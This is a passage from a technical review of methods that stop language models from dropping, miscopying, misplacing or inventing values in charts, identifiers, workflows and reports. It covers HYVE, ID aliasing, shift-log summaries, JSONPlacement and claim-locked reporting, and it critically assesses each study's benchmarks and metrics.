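In the network example, the user would then get a chart with three points instead of 2,304. The chart would be valid JSON that fits the schema, and all three points would be correct. An engineer would probably notice a line chart without lines, but a bar chart with only the first three of 40 categories could easily pass for complete, and nothing in it would cause a program to reject it. SymGen's "undefined" at least makes the failure visible.

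Developers could prevent this quite easily. The code already has the query's results, so it can compare the number of rows with the number of points in the chart and report an error if they differ. Tan and colleagues don't describe such a check or report how often the code returned an unfilled template in their tests.

### The chart results

They tested HYVE on 11 sets of tasks, including 100 line charts and 100 bar charts. For comparison, the same model received the original JSON and wrote the whole chart itself. A program scored how similar each chart's data was to a reference, from 0 to 1. Each cell in the table gives the figure for free-form generation first, then the one for HYVE.

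| Task and model | Average similarity | Tokens for 100 charts | Seconds per chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line charts, GPT-4.1 | 0.41 → 0.95 | 3.0 million → 369,400 | 47.9 → 8.9 |
| Line charts, GPT-5 | 0.68 → 0.97 | 4.2 million → 748,000 | 125.1 → 39.8 |
| Bar charts, GPT-4.1 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.5 million → 132,500 | 32.9 → 3.1 |
| Bar charts, GPT-5 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 1.8 million → 251,800 | 75.3 → 12.7 |

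In free form, GPT-4.1 used about 30,000 tokens per line chart, because it had to read all the measurements and write them out again. With HYVE, it used about 3,700. This reduction doesn't depend on how well a model copies, so newer models would probably benefit too.

The similarity results vary much more. GPT-4.1's line charts improved greatly with HYVE, but its bar charts were already almost perfect without it. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 at free-form line charts and worse at bar charts, which Tan and colleagues don't explain. Both models date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how large the difference would be with current models.

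Without HYVE, 17% of GPT-4.1's line charts had a perfect score and 44% scored zero. The other 39% must have averaged about 0.6 to bring the overall average to 0.41, so the average alone doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 failed completely. With HYVE, 76% of the charts were perfect. The other 24% must have averaged about 0.8, and at most 5% of all the charts can have scored zero, because the overall average was 0.95.

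About a quarter of the line charts were still imperfect, even though code had access to every measurement. The likely causes are a wrong query, a wrong mapping, an unfilled template, or a model that wrote the points itself. An analysis of those 24 charts would have been useful, because each problem needs a different solution.

### What the similarity score measures

The score combines three measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

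$$S = \sqrt[3]{D \cdot C \cdot R}$$

$D$ is based on dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one line along the time axis to find its best match with the other. $C$ is cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between the values. $R$ is correlation, which measures whether the two lines rise and fall together. The score is the product of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

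Correlation, cosine similarity and time-warping all compare the shapes of the lines, and none counts wrong values. Suppose a series has 768 measurements with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, and the model writes 11.7 instead of 17.7 for one of them. The correlation is still 0.997 and the cosine similarity is above 0.9999. The chart will score about 0.999, which rounds to 1.00, although it contains a made-up value. If the model instead multiplies every measurement by 1,000 by mixing up seconds and milliseconds, the correlation and cosine similarity stay at exactly 1. Only the time-warping part could reveal the error, and it won't if the program rescales both lines first.

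The effect of missing points is also unclear. Unlike time warping, correlation and cosine similarity only work on lists of the same length. A program could cut the longer list, pad the shorter one with zeros or interpolate the missing points, and each method would give a different score. Tan and colleagues don't say which they used.

A better test for this purpose would compare the numbers one by one. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 1,482 chart tasks based on scientific papers, company filings and market reports. Its scoring program pairs each number in the model's data with at most one number in the reference data. It uses the pairs to compute an F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's numbers that are in the reference, with *recall*, the share of the reference numbers that the model included.

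Precision and recall would distinguish omitted points from made-up ones in a long chart, which a single similarity score can't do. A model that correctly copies 100 of 778 points and then stops has a precision of 100%, a recall of 13% and an F1 score of 0.23. One that writes 778 points but makes up half of them has a precision and recall of 50%.

This matching ignores labels. If a model swaps the measurements for Newark and New York, every number still has a match, so the score is perfect.

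Tang and colleagues also had a model check whether each finished chart followed the instructions and presented the data properly. On the market reports, Gemini 3 Pro's charts passed 74% of these checks, but its F1 score for the numbers it had to plot was only 0.45. A chart can therefore look right even when many of its numbers are wrong or missing. The models had to find the numbers in reports that averaged 218 pages and then do calculations with them, so these scores don't measure how well a model copies a list from its prompt.

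### Missing points or made-up ones

Tan and colleagues describe a failure of omission. GPT-4.1 wrote only 40 to 120 points of a series that should have had 778, leaving out 85% to 95% of them. The points it did write may all have been correct. In an earlier blog post about the same system, Cisco says this happens even when the whole input fits into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

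Haque and colleagues independently found the same problem when they tested copying long lists of decimals into code. On average, the models' code contained 63% of the numbers from a list of 100, 16% from a list of 300 and 7% from a list of 500. In some runs the model copied a good part of the list and then stopped, and the best run contained 271 of 500 numbers. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500, the output looked like code but contained none of the numbers.

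GPT-4.1's line charts were similarly uneven, with many complete failures and some perfect results. But Haque and colleagues searched only for the expected numbers, so their test can't distinguish an output full of made-up decimals from one with rounded values or hardly any numbers. Together, the two studies are good evidence that models of that period couldn't be trusted to write long lists in full, but neither study measured how many values the models made up.

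HYVE rules out made-up values in the lists it fills, under the same conditions as any other filled template. The experiments don't show how many made-up values those lists would have contained without it.

One test result could easily mislead. Tan and colleagues turned off HYVE's parts one at a time and reran the bar-chart test with GPT-4.1 to find out which parts matter. The table compares three of these results with the free-form score from the main experiment.

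| Version | Average similarity | Tokens for 100 charts |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form generation from the original JSON | 0.99 | 1.5 million |
| Full HYVE | 0.99 | 132,500 |
| HYVE without shortening the data | 0.73 | 928,700 |
| HYVE without queries and filling | 0.06 | 132,300 |

Without queries and filling, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.06. Tan and colleagues take this as confirmation that models often cut lists short partway through. But this version of HYVE still hid most of the data from the model, so the model couldn't have written the missing values however well it copied. The fall shows that a system that hides data has to restore it afterwards. The comparison with free-form generation is in the first two rows, where the scores are the same.

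This version could have provided evidence about fabrication, because a model that has seen only a few bars and has to draw a full chart can either stop after those few or invent the rest. But the paper gives only the similarity score, not the number of invented bars.

The 0.73 is also odd. When HYVE doesn't shorten the data, there is nothing to restore, so the model should write all the bars itself, much as in free-form generation. Tan and colleagues suggest that the long prompt made GPT-4.1 overlook things, but length can't be the whole explanation, because free-form generation from the original JSON used even more tokens and scored 0.99. HYVE's layout may be part of the cause. The original records keep each category next to its value, whereas the column view puts categories and values in separate lists, so the model has to match them up.

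Tan and colleagues compared HYVE only with models that had no tools. An assistant that can run code could also avoid writing out the points, by writing a short Python program that reads the measurements from a file and plots them. Haque and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the model plans and ordinary software produces the exact values. HYVE has the advantages of needing no general code execution and at most two model calls, but a direct comparison would show whether its template and mappings are worth the added complexity.

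### Answers that need a calculation

The third route, in which the model writes the final answer from a query's results, was the main factor in a test called TOON-QA, the only public dataset Tan and colleagues used. The dataset comes from the developers of TOON, a compact notation for JSON data, and has questions such as how many orders have the status "processing" and contain at least three items. Tan and colleagues selected 154 questions and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

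| | Correct answers | Tokens for all questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, free-form | 47% | 1.3 million | 1.35 |
| GPT-4.1 with HYVE | 93% | 153,800 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5, free-form | 96% | 1.4 million | 5.48 |
| GPT-5 with HYVE | 98% | 182,400 | 2.71 |

HYVE almost doubled GPT-4.1's score. For GPT-5, the difference was only about three questions. HYVE also made GPT-5 faster but GPT-4.1 slower, because GPT-4.1 was already so fast that the second call added more time than the shorter prompt saved.

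Most of GPT-4.1's mistakes were probably calculation errors. TOON's *Benchmarks* page reports that four small models, given the data in JSON, answered 99.3% of questions correctly when the answer was a value in a single record, but only 48.8% when it was a total, an average or a simple count, and 50.5% when several conditions applied. So these models could find and copy a value, but they couldn't reliably count or add up records. Lookup questions make up a quarter of the 154. If GPT-4.1 also got nearly all of these right, it answered only about 30% of the others correctly.

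A database does such calculations exactly if the query is right. The final answer is then usually a single number, which a model rarely miscopies. The gain from 47% to 93% is therefore good evidence for letting the database calculate but little evidence about filling, because no code inserts the result into the answer.

The choice of questions and the marking both affect the result. Tan and colleagues class 58% of their questions as aggregation (totals, averages and counts), compared with 30% in TOON's own set of 209. They seem to sort questions somewhat differently, since one of their aggregation examples has two conditions and would count as filtering in TOON's set. But their selection also has fewer lookups, where a query helps least. TOON's marking is also more generous, accepting "$50,000" for 50000, which an exact match counts as wrong. A few of GPT-4.1's errors may therefore be differences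 in format.

When Tan and colleagues turned off queries and filling, GPT-4.1 got 38% of the answers right. As with the bar charts, this version hides data with no way to get it back, so the fair baseline is the 47% GPT-4.1 got with everything in the prompt.

### Cisco as developer and evaluator

The people who built HYVE also designed most of its tests and chose the measures. Most of the datasets are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the chart experiments or examine the charts that went wrong. A program computes the chart scores and checks for exact matches, but GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 marked the answers on the other eight test sets from 1 to 5.

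Tan and colleagues describe the data as real-world networking data, but some of it doesn't seem to be. In their example bar chart, the categories are "sediment", "nonsense" and "cloud", in a field called `expansionism`. These look like randomly generated words, perhaps used to disguise customer data. Such charts can still test copying, but they don't show how well the system handles the messy labels in a company's actual records.

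In February 2026, two months before the paper, Cisco described the system in its blog post under the name ACE (Analytics Context Engineering). Cisco was already using it in AI Canvas, where it supports network troubleshooting. The post also reports a test on 100 line charts. GPT-4.1 alone had a similarity of 0.410, as in the paper, but with the system it reached only 0.786, compared with 0.95 in the paper. The times per chart and the token savings are almost identical in both accounts, so both tests probably used the same 100 charts.

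Neither account explains the improvement. If the scoring had changed, GPT-4.1's own score would probably have changed too, and a change to the prompts would probably have affected the times. The figures would fit a correction to the filling code, which the developers could have tested on the model outputs they already had. Correcting errors is normal, but if the developers found them in the same 100 charts they later used for the published score, 0.95 is probably too high an estimate for new charts.

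The post also includes a test closer to the problem of wrong values, in which the task was to find a few fields, such as a network's identifier, in long, repetitive JSON. In 500 tests, the system corrected 42 errors that GPT-4.1 had made without it. The post doesn't report whether the system introduced any new errors, or how many of the 42 were made-up values rather than real ones from the wrong field. In the paper's larger version, with 4,096 tasks, GPT-4.1's average score went from 4.94 to 4.95 out of 5, while the number of tokens fell by about 70%.

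HYVE made almost no difference to written reports. In 84 tasks, the model had to turn a troubleshooting session into a report with sections and a timeline. GPT-4.1's average score went from 4.43 to 4.46 and GPT-5's from 3.82 to 3.85, which is within normal variation. Token use hardly changed either, because the sessions didn't contain the long lists that HYVE shortens.

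## Choosing records by identifier and putting values in the right place, 2024 to 2026

In HYVE, a query selects the values and path mappings determine where they go. But a query can't make every selection. If a company wants to assign each line of an invoice to a spending category, something has to recognise that "replacement laptop chargers" belongs under IT equipment. A model is good at this. Instead of writing out the category's record, it can return the record's *identifier*, which is its unique code or number, and software can then copy the record.

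1. Code lists the available categories in the prompt, each with its identifier and name.
2. The model reads the invoice line and returns one identifier.
3. Code looks up the identifier and copies the category's name, budget code and other fields from the database.

The identifier works like a placeholder for a whole record. The model can also return decisions that the database doesn't contain, such as whether a fault still needs attention, and code attaches them to the record with the same identifier. The model can't swap digits in the copied fields. But it still writes the identifier one token at a time, so it can get the identifier wrong or make one up.

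### Made-up identifiers

Current models often make up identifiers when they have to rely on memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that numbers each disease, finding and procedure. Depending on the model and the prompt, 10.9% to 19.3% of the codes didn't exist in the current US edition. If each distinct code is counted only once, the range is 19% to 55%.

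Short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, caused the most trouble. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a correct code for MCV, but from a different vocabulary. About 4% of the distinct codes were real but out of date, which is hard to avoid when a model learns from texts that mix many editions.

A SNOMED code ends in a check digit, which a program can calculate from the other digits. A random final digit is right only one time in ten, so checking it catches most made-up codes without a database. Nearly all the distinct made-up codes broke the format's rules, usually because the check digit was wrong.

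Born and colleagues also tried a version in which a program searched SNOMED for five candidate codes for each phrase and the model picked one. GPT-5.2 then made up no codes, and the two Claude models made up one each.

The chosen codes were still often wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's F1 score fell from 61% without candidate codes to 23% with them, possibly because the search often left out the right code. But the average overlap with the reference labels rose from 9% to 15%, so it isn't clear whether the candidates helped or hurt overall.

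These accuracy scores deserve some caution. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system. They also relabelled the test data with a commercial language engine, and they acknowledge that this favours their own model. The counts of made-up codes don't have this problem, because anyone can check whether a code is in SNOMED.

### Catching and preventing them

As with the passage titles in deterministic quoting, the lookup detects any identifier that matches no record. It can't detect a wrong identifier that belongs to another record.

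A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-4o hallucinates inventing IDs from provided list*, describes a recipe app in which GPT-4o had to choose from a list of numbered ingredients. The developer estimated that the model gave the wrong number about 10% of the time, although the name looked right. For example, it gave flour the number 3 instead of 345. The schema didn't prevent this because it required only an integer. This is one person's experience with an old model, but it shows the risk. If 3 had been the number for fish sauce, the lookup would have succeeded and put fish sauce in the recipe instead of flour.

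Asking the model for the name as well as the identifier helps catch such cases. AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant*, a guide for people who maintain scientific databases, recommends checking both against the official source. In the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, GO:0005515 means "protein binding". If a model writes that identifier with "DNA binding", code can flag the mismatch. The check won't catch the error if the model chooses the wrong term but gives that term's correct name and identifier.

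As with field names, constrained decoding can rule out made-up identifiers if the schema lists the allowed values. OpenAI supports such lists but limits their length. Another forum post, *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, quotes an error message saying that a schema had 520 values when the maximum was 500. OpenAI may have changed the limit since, but a vocabulary as large as SNOMED would probably still need a search to narrow the list first.

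Developers can also give records shorter identifiers. Many databases use *UUIDs*, random-looking strings of 36 characters such as `019befe8-7c7e-7f5e-a498-b0fcc6cf8603`. Before calling the model, code replaces each UUID with a short alias and stores the pairs. Afterwards, it converts the aliases in the model's output back to UUIDs.

Hale, in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, measured how the form of an identifier affects accuracy for Boundary, a company that makes programming tools for language models. Claude Haiku had to group 200 items under 100 identifiers and count them. It averaged 48.5 errors with UUIDs and 5.5 when small whole numbers replaced them. Claude Opus 4 reached 100% accuracy with whole numbers and 80% with UUIDs. With 100 items and 50 identifiers, the choice made little difference.

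Hale ran the Haiku test only twice, and the two UUID runs had 29 and 68 errors, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The error total also includes wrong counts, which aren't identifier errors. But it is plausible that short numbers cause fewer errors than UUIDs, since a UUID takes about 24 tokens by Hale's count and a number below 1,000 can take one. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports the same benefit from replacing UUIDs with meaningful names or simple numbering, but gives no figures.

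Small numbers lead to fewer errors than UUIDs, but these accounts don't discuss that the remaining errors are harder to detect. If a prompt numbers 100 categories from 1 to 100, any wrong number in that range belongs to a real category, so the lookup will accept it. A mistyped UUID almost never matches another record.

Random aliases of six letters and digits are a good compromise. Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* describes using them to sort invoice lines into spending categories. There are about two billion possible aliases, so a miscopied alias will rarely match another in use, and an unknown alias returns nothing. Dexter's own reason for choosing them was that the model confused plain numbers with the prices and quantities on the invoices. The model can still pick the wrong category's alias, and the invoice line is then misfiled without any error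 message.

### ServiceNow's workflow generator

ServiceNow, whose software automates office processes, had the same problem with names. A user describes a process in ordinary words, such as logging the time whenever a new issue arrives and copying the issue to another table. The model turns this description into a JSON list of steps, such as `log` and `create_record`, which the software can run. Every step has to exist in the customer's installation, which may have tens of thousands of steps, including some the customer added.

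Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024), in *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned models for this task with and without search. A small search model finds steps and database tables that seem relevant to the request, and code adds their names to the prompt. The table gives the share of output names that didn't exist, first without these suggestions and then with them, for 157 requests by expert users.

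| Model | Non-existent steps | Non-existent tables |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 15.7% → 7.2% | 19.2% → 4.4% |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 14.0% → 1.7% | 21.4% → 3.0% |
| StarCoderBase-7B | 13.7% → 1.9% | 20.6% → 4.2% |
| StarCoderBase (15.5B) | 16.0% → 4.0% | 19.4% → 1.6% |

These figures are now history. StarCoderBase dates from 2023, and the rates don't show how often a current model would make up a step.

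The suggestions removed most of the made-up steps but hardly improved the choice of steps. For the 7B model, the overlap between its steps and the expected ones was 0.669 without suggestions and 0.672 with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model did choose the correct event to start a workflow more often, 66% of the time with suggestions compared with 55% without.

In one example, the search missed `send_slack_message`, so the model used `send_notification` instead. This is a wrong-reference error involving a step rather than a field, and neither a lookup nor a grammar would prevent it. Béchard and Marquez Ayala report that the product marks any non-existent step and prompts the user to correct it before continuing.

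The suggestions also helped with workflows from five other ServiceNow installations, which used many steps and tables that were not in the training data. With them, an average of 1.8% of the steps and 6.6% of the tables didn't exist. Without them, the same model made up 42.8% of the tables but still only about 2% of the steps, because it fell back on steps it had learned in training. Averages can hide errors with rare names. In two of the five installations, 13% of the distinct step names were made up even with suggestions.

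In a later version, described in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes an outline of the steps, then fills in the details of each step using further searches for tables, columns and values. Some details are placeholders that the workflow fills in each time it runs. For example, `assigned_to={{record_update.current}}` selects the incidents assigned to whichever user has just become inactive.

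They measured how similar the workflows were to the expected ones but didn't report how often names were made up, so there is no 2025 figure to compare with the earlier rates. When they simulated a search that always found every necessary step, the similarity scores of four models rose by only 1 to 4 points out of 100. Most of the remaining errors in the outlines therefore came from the model, not from steps the search missed.

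### Microsoft's shift logs

Microsoft applied identifiers to a whole document in a project that summarises industrial shift logs for the next crew. Its paper, *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (June 2026), first describes a prototype in which a model read the entire log and wrote the entire summary as JSON. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. A summary might list no pending tasks even though the log contained some.

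Constrained decoding could have forced the model to include every section, but the model could still have left them empty. A schema that also forbade empty lists would be risky here, because after a quiet shift the model would have to make up an event to satisfy it.

The developers instead went through the output fields in a spreadsheet and asked whether each one simply repeated a value from the log. More than half did, including times, severity levels and the operators' descriptions. They then divided the work into four passes, of which the first three build the summary:

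1. **Extraction.** Code copies these fields from the log and puts the events in order.
2. **Decisions.** The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need interpretation, such as the type of event. It gives every answer with the entry's identifier.
3. **Merge.** Code combines the two, without a model.

Simplified, the merge for one section looks like this:

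```
for entry_id in chosen_entries:
    source = log[entry_id]
    section.append({
        "time": source["time"],
        "severity": source["severity"],
        "type": decisions[entry_id]["type"]
    })
```

The time and severity always come from the log. If the model returns a different severity, the code ignores it and records the discrepancy. After the merge, a model links the summary's conclusions to log entries, but Microsoft describes this fourth pass as the least validated.

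A made-up identifier would stop this loop with an error, since the log has no such entry. An omitted identifier is more dangerous because the loop only goes through the entries that the model returned, so any entry the model doesn't assign to a section silently disappears from the summary. Developers can catch this by checking that every identifier in the log appears in the model's answer.

The model still writes some values. For one field, it has to find an equipment number or similar identifier in an operator's free text, and it could copy the identifier incorrectly.

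On 15 test logs, the share of summaries with all required sections rose from 0% to 47% with the new design. In every remaining failure, the operator had logged no system conditions for the shift. The developers changed the code to write an entry stating what it had checked and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73% and then to 100%.

All 15 logs were synthetic, so the results may not hold for real logs, which have abbreviations and gaps. The 100% measures only whether the sections have content, not whether the model put each event in the right section, and some of the increase came from code that writes "nothing found". The copied fields matched the log in every case, as the design guarantees, but Microsoft didn't check how often the prototype had got them wrong.

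### Right values under the wrong record

In Microsoft's summaries, code builds each record and the model chooses which section it goes in. A model that writes the whole structure can also put a correct record in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues isolated this error in *Right Values, Wrong Places* with a task called JSONPlacement.

Each task gives the model 48 delivery addresses in random order, each labelled with a tenant, order, shipment, package and role (sender or recipient). The model has to arrange them in nested JSON, with one level for each of these five labels. A simple program can do this correctly, and a real system should use one. The task is useful for testing models because the input is complete and unambiguous, so any misplaced address must come from an error in organising the output, not from misunderstanding a text.

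The table shows results for six open-weight models on 24 tasks. The last column is for a second set of 24 tasks, also with five levels but a different number of branches at some levels.

| Model | Values kept | Values in the right place | Tasks fully correct | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.0% | 53.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95.8% | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.6% | 83.5% | 0 | 0 |
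| Gemma 4 12B | 97.2% | 53.4% | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 20 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 23 | 12 |

Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. The two larger models did far better, though each still got half of the second set at least slightly wrong. The Qwen and Gemma models ran with reasoning mode off, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the leading proprietary models, so the problem may be smaller in systems that use those models.

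The size and shape of the output also affected accuracy. With only 16 addresses, the 8B to 12B models got between 10 and 20 of 24 tasks fully right. With 48 addresses but only two levels, Gemma 4 12B got 22 right.

Zhang and colleagues found two types of error. In a *record-assignment error*, the model puts an address in a valid place that belongs to another address. For example, two tenants might each have an order o30 with a shipment s41, and the model puts the first tenant's address under the second tenant. In a *hierarchy-realization error*, the levels are wrong, usually because the model closes a bracket too early or too late.

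Gemma 4 12B's low score came almost entirely from bracket errors. It wrote 497 addresses outside the intended structure and only 8 in another address's place. In a later test with two tenants per task, Gemma closed the list of tenants too early in 14 outputs, which left 336 addresses outside the structure, exactly 24 per output, or all the addresses of one tenant. The 53.4% score therefore reflects a small number of mistakes that each misplaced many addresses.

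Zhang and colleagues traced about 81% of the misplaced values to a source, and 98.6% of those had moved with the rest of their record. The error is hard to see because the city, street and name at a misplaced address still match each other. Asking the models to check each record's position before answering made no significant difference.

### Sorting the input and writing full paths

Each type of error had a possible remedy. When the addresses are in random order, the model has to find those that belong together as it writes. Sorting them into the order of the output removes this work. The model can avoid bracket errors by writing each address as a separate entry labelled with its full path, such as `/tenants/t17/orders/o30/shipments/s41/packages/p22/addresses/sender`. Code then builds the levels from the paths.

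Zhang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before creating new tasks. They expected each remedy to reduce only its own type of error and the combination to work best. The table shows the number of fully correct outputs out of 48 for the two sets of tasks combined.

| Model | Neither | Sorted input | Full paths | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 47 | 0 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 | 10 | 13 | 48 |
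| Ministral 3 8B | 0 | 19 | 0 | 48 |

The predictions were correct, and the two remedies together made every output exact. Full paths lengthened the sorted outputs by only 5% to 28%. With sorted input alone, the larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, each got all 72 tasks right, with up to 96 addresses.

The combination also worked on 48 tasks with real data about the atoms in proteins. Without it, Ministral kept 99.9% of the values but put only 22% in the right place, mostly because it labelled atoms with their serial numbers, which are also genuine identifiers, instead of their names.

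Short identifiers can cause errors when they are reused within a prompt. In a test with Boston bus timetables, Zhang and colleagues replaced the original trip numbers with `t1` and `t2`, which they reused for every route and direction. Gemma 4 12B's correct outputs fell from 24 of 24 to 17, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 8 to 3. Sorting the input brought both models to 24. Many of the new errors put a stop under a trip with the same identifier on another route, so short identifiers should be unique across the whole prompt, as they are in Dexter's system.

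Constrained decoding also helped with brackets, but it could cause omissions. In a test with sorted input, a grammar that fixed the levels made Ministral correct on every task. Gemma could no longer close the list of tenants too early, so it left out the second tenant in 36 of 48 outputs. Its outputs were all correct only when the grammar also required two tenants.

A program that can sort the records by tenant and order can also build the finished structure without the model. Sorting is more useful when the model has other work to do on each record, such as rewriting a description. If the model first has to infer from a text where a record belongs, there may be nothing to sort by, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test that case.

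### Letting code decide the position

The models in these tests wrote the values themselves, but filling a template wouldn't correct a misplaced record. Suppose a report lists a company's branches by region, and the model puts the Leeds branch under the South instead of the North. The placeholder `{{ leeds.revenue }}` fetches the right figure, and the branch's name and address are also right. But readers will think Leeds is a southern branch, and anyone who adds up the South's revenue will get the wrong total.

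If the database has a column for the region, code should use it to group the branches, and the model should write a template for only one branch. Code can then repeat that template for each record, so the model doesn't have to track which branch it has reached or which brackets are open. When placement depends on judgement, as with the sections of a shift summary, code can check that every identifier appears exactly once but not that the model chose the right section.

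## Fixing the claims before the model writes, August 2026

A model that chooses which facts to report can leave out an important one, even when code inserts every value under the right record. Its choice may also change from run to run. One report may state that a company's profit rose, while the next adds that the rise came only from selling a building.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against systems in which a model chooses what fills a template's slots. The paper proposes *claim-locked reporting* instead. Before the model writes anything, code chooses the claims and fixes each claim's numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the report may word it.

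### How a correct number misleads

The paper's main example compares the brains of people with obesity and people of normal weight. Functional MRI scans show activity in 246 brain regions, which form 30,135 pairs. Two regions count as connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together. For each pair, a regression tests whether the strength of the connection differs between the two groups.

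Among 428 people scanned at the researchers' institution, 10,041 connections, a third of all pairs, differed significantly. A report could copy this number correctly and still include the claim that obesity has a widespread, independent effect on brain connections.

However, the groups are based on body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. People with a BMI of 30 or more are in the obese group, and those below 25 are in the normal-weight group. A second regression includes each person's exact BMI to test whether the group makes any further difference, and only 8 connections remain significant. In a public dataset of 712 people, the number of significant connections falls from 550 to 0. The group label therefore adds almost no information beyond BMI, and a report that gives only the first regression's results leaves this out.

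Reporting only the 8 would also mislead readers. The label is a coarse version of BMI, so it explains little more once BMI is in the regression, even if weight is strongly related to brain connections. Readers need both numbers and an explanation of why they differ. Fan and colleagues treat the example as a test of reporting, not as a finding about obesity.

### How claim-locked reporting works

1. **Evidence record.** Statistical software analyses the data and stores the results. For clinical trials, the record comes from a public dataset and contains the treatment, the comparison, the outcome, the direction of the effect and the passage with the numbers.
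2. **Claim ledger.** A program turns the record into a list of claims. Each has a standard wording, its numbers and pointers to the results they came from. If a required field has no valid pointer, the program doesn't create the claim.
3. **Risk auditor.** Fixed rules check each claim for known mistakes, such as treating a group label as independent of the measurement behind it. The auditor tags the claim but doesn't change it.
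4. **Policy controller.** Based on the tags, code lowers the permitted strength of the wording, adds forbidden phrases or excludes the claim. It can never raise the strength.
5. **Renderer.** Code writes the numbers, tables, names and directions from the ledger.
6. **Writer.** The model writes short connecting paragraphs under the remaining constraints.

Slightly simplified, the ledger entry for the brain example looks like this:

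```
numbers:    10041 before, 8 after, 99.9% drop
source:     both regressions
direction:  absorbed after adjusting for BMI
risk:       group label depends on BMI
strength:   cautious
forbidden:  "independent obesity effect"
```

The renderer can't print the 10,041 without the 8 because both counts belong to one claim. The ban on certain phrases is less secure because it is given to the model as an instruction, and Fan and colleagues don't describe a program that searches the finished text for those phrases.

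In 1983, Kukich also used rules to choose the messages in stock reports. Satyrn's developers likewise fixed the analyses in advance, but its model then wrote every number in the report.

### Seven ways to write the same report

Fan and colleagues compared seven methods, all with the same evidence record:

- *Free-form*: the model writes the report with a general instruction to rely on the record.
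- *Prompt-only*: the prompt also warns against unsupported numbers, reversed directions and overstatement.
- *Structured*: the output has to follow a fixed format.
- *Retrieval*: the record comes in labelled blocks, and the model has to base its report on them.
- *Post-hoc verifier*: a second model call checks and revises the first draft.
- *Hybrid template*: the model chooses values and claims for the slots of a fixed template, and code turns the slots into text.
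- *Claim-locked*: the full system described above.

People wrote the hybrid template and the model filled it, which reverses the roles in SymGen. Some slots ended up with numbers that weren't in the record. A lookup could never produce those numbers, so the model must have been able to write values itself. The hybrid template's results therefore apply only partly to templates that code fills from a database.

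The researchers used Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the reports, running each model several times with different random seeds. Two groups of people, two models and five seeds gave 20 brain reports per method. For the clinical trials, 200 records, two models and two seeds gave 800 short reports per method.

To measure whether repeated runs gave the same numbers, they used the Jaccard index. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of numbers in two reports, it is

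$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

that is, the count of shared numbers divided by the count of different numbers in both reports together. Suppose one summary gives the revenue of the North and of the South, and another gives the revenue of the North and the gap between the regions. They share one number out of three, so the overlap is 33%. Fan and colleagues call this overlap *reproducibility*.

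Two numbers count as the same if they differ by 5% or less. This keeps rounding from lowering the score, but it also means 4,821,350 matches 4,812,350. The check for unsupported numbers uses the same tolerance, so it can't detect most swapped digits.

### Reproducibility across runs

The first table gives the results for the brain reports. An unmatched number is one that the program could not match to the evidence record. An overstated sentence contains a word such as "robust" or "causal" without a hedge such as "may".

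| Brain reports | Reproducibility | Unmatched numbers per report | Overstated sentences per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 32.3% | 0.55 | 2.95 |
| Prompt-only | 26.0% | 0.55 | 1.95 |
| Structured | 22.0% | 0.35 | 1.85 |
| Retrieval | 24.1% | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Post-hoc verifier | 15.2% | 0.90 | 2.75 |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The second table covers the clinical trials. Its last column comes from a smaller human audit and leaves out reports with no clear direction.

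| Trial reports | Reproducibility | Unmatched numbers per report | Reports with the direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 74.7% | 0.27 | 12.0% |
| Prompt-only | 85.9% | 0.25 | 8.9% |
| Structured | 90.0% | 0.25 | 11.2% |
| Retrieval | 73.2% | 0.23 | 5.6% |
| Post-hoc verifier | 74.8% | 0.24 | 10.1% |
| Hybrid template | 79.5% | 0.11 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 100.0% | 0.23 | 0.0% |

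Claim-locked reporting was 37.4 percentage points more reproducible than the hybrid template on the brain reports and 20.5 points more on the trials. The brain-report figure is imprecise because each method had only 20 reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1 to 59.7 points.

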